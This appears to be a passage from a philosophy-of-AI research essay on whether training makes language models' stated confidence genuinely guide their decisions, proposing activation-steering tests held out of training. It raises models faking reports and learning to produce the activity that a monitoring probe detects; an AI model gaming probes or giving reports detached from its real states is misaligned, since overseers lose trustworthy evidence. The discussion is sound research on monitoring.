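A good reply to this worry is that training might give a model a real connection between its reports and its decisions, rather than teach it to fake one. Adjusting a bathroom scale until it shows the right weight makes it a better scale, even if it passes its tests only because of the adjustment. On an interpretationist view, if a model comes to report 60%, bet at 60% and plan at 60% wherever the matter arises, then its quasi-credence is 0.6, whatever it was before. The flight experiment shows that training can install a state that guides a model's choices. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) makes a related case for models trained on expressions of how they react to events. Those models' stated confidence and expectations of bad treatment also changed.

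The comparison with the scale breaks down in one respect, because we have no model with a known credence to use as we would use a known weight. Anyone who makes this reply therefore needs evidence that the link holds beyond the training examples. Yamin and colleagues trained models to write out a calculation, and the decision these models make follows from a number they have just written. The decision could agree with that number even if the number had no connection with anything else the model does.

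Researchers could test for a real link by combining the two October studies. They could shift the internal activity that carries a model's estimate of a student's risk, then check whether the reported probability changes and whether decisions of a kind left out of training change with it. If both did, a shared state would be the natural explanation. If only the report changed, training would have taught the model only what to report. Developers would have to leave this test out of training for it to stay informative. Friedl and colleagues suggest providing feedback during training with methods that read a network's internal states. Their theorem would not cover such feedback, because it uses more than behaviour. But a model trained on a probe's feedback might learn to produce the activity that the probe detects, which would make the probe weaker evidence too.
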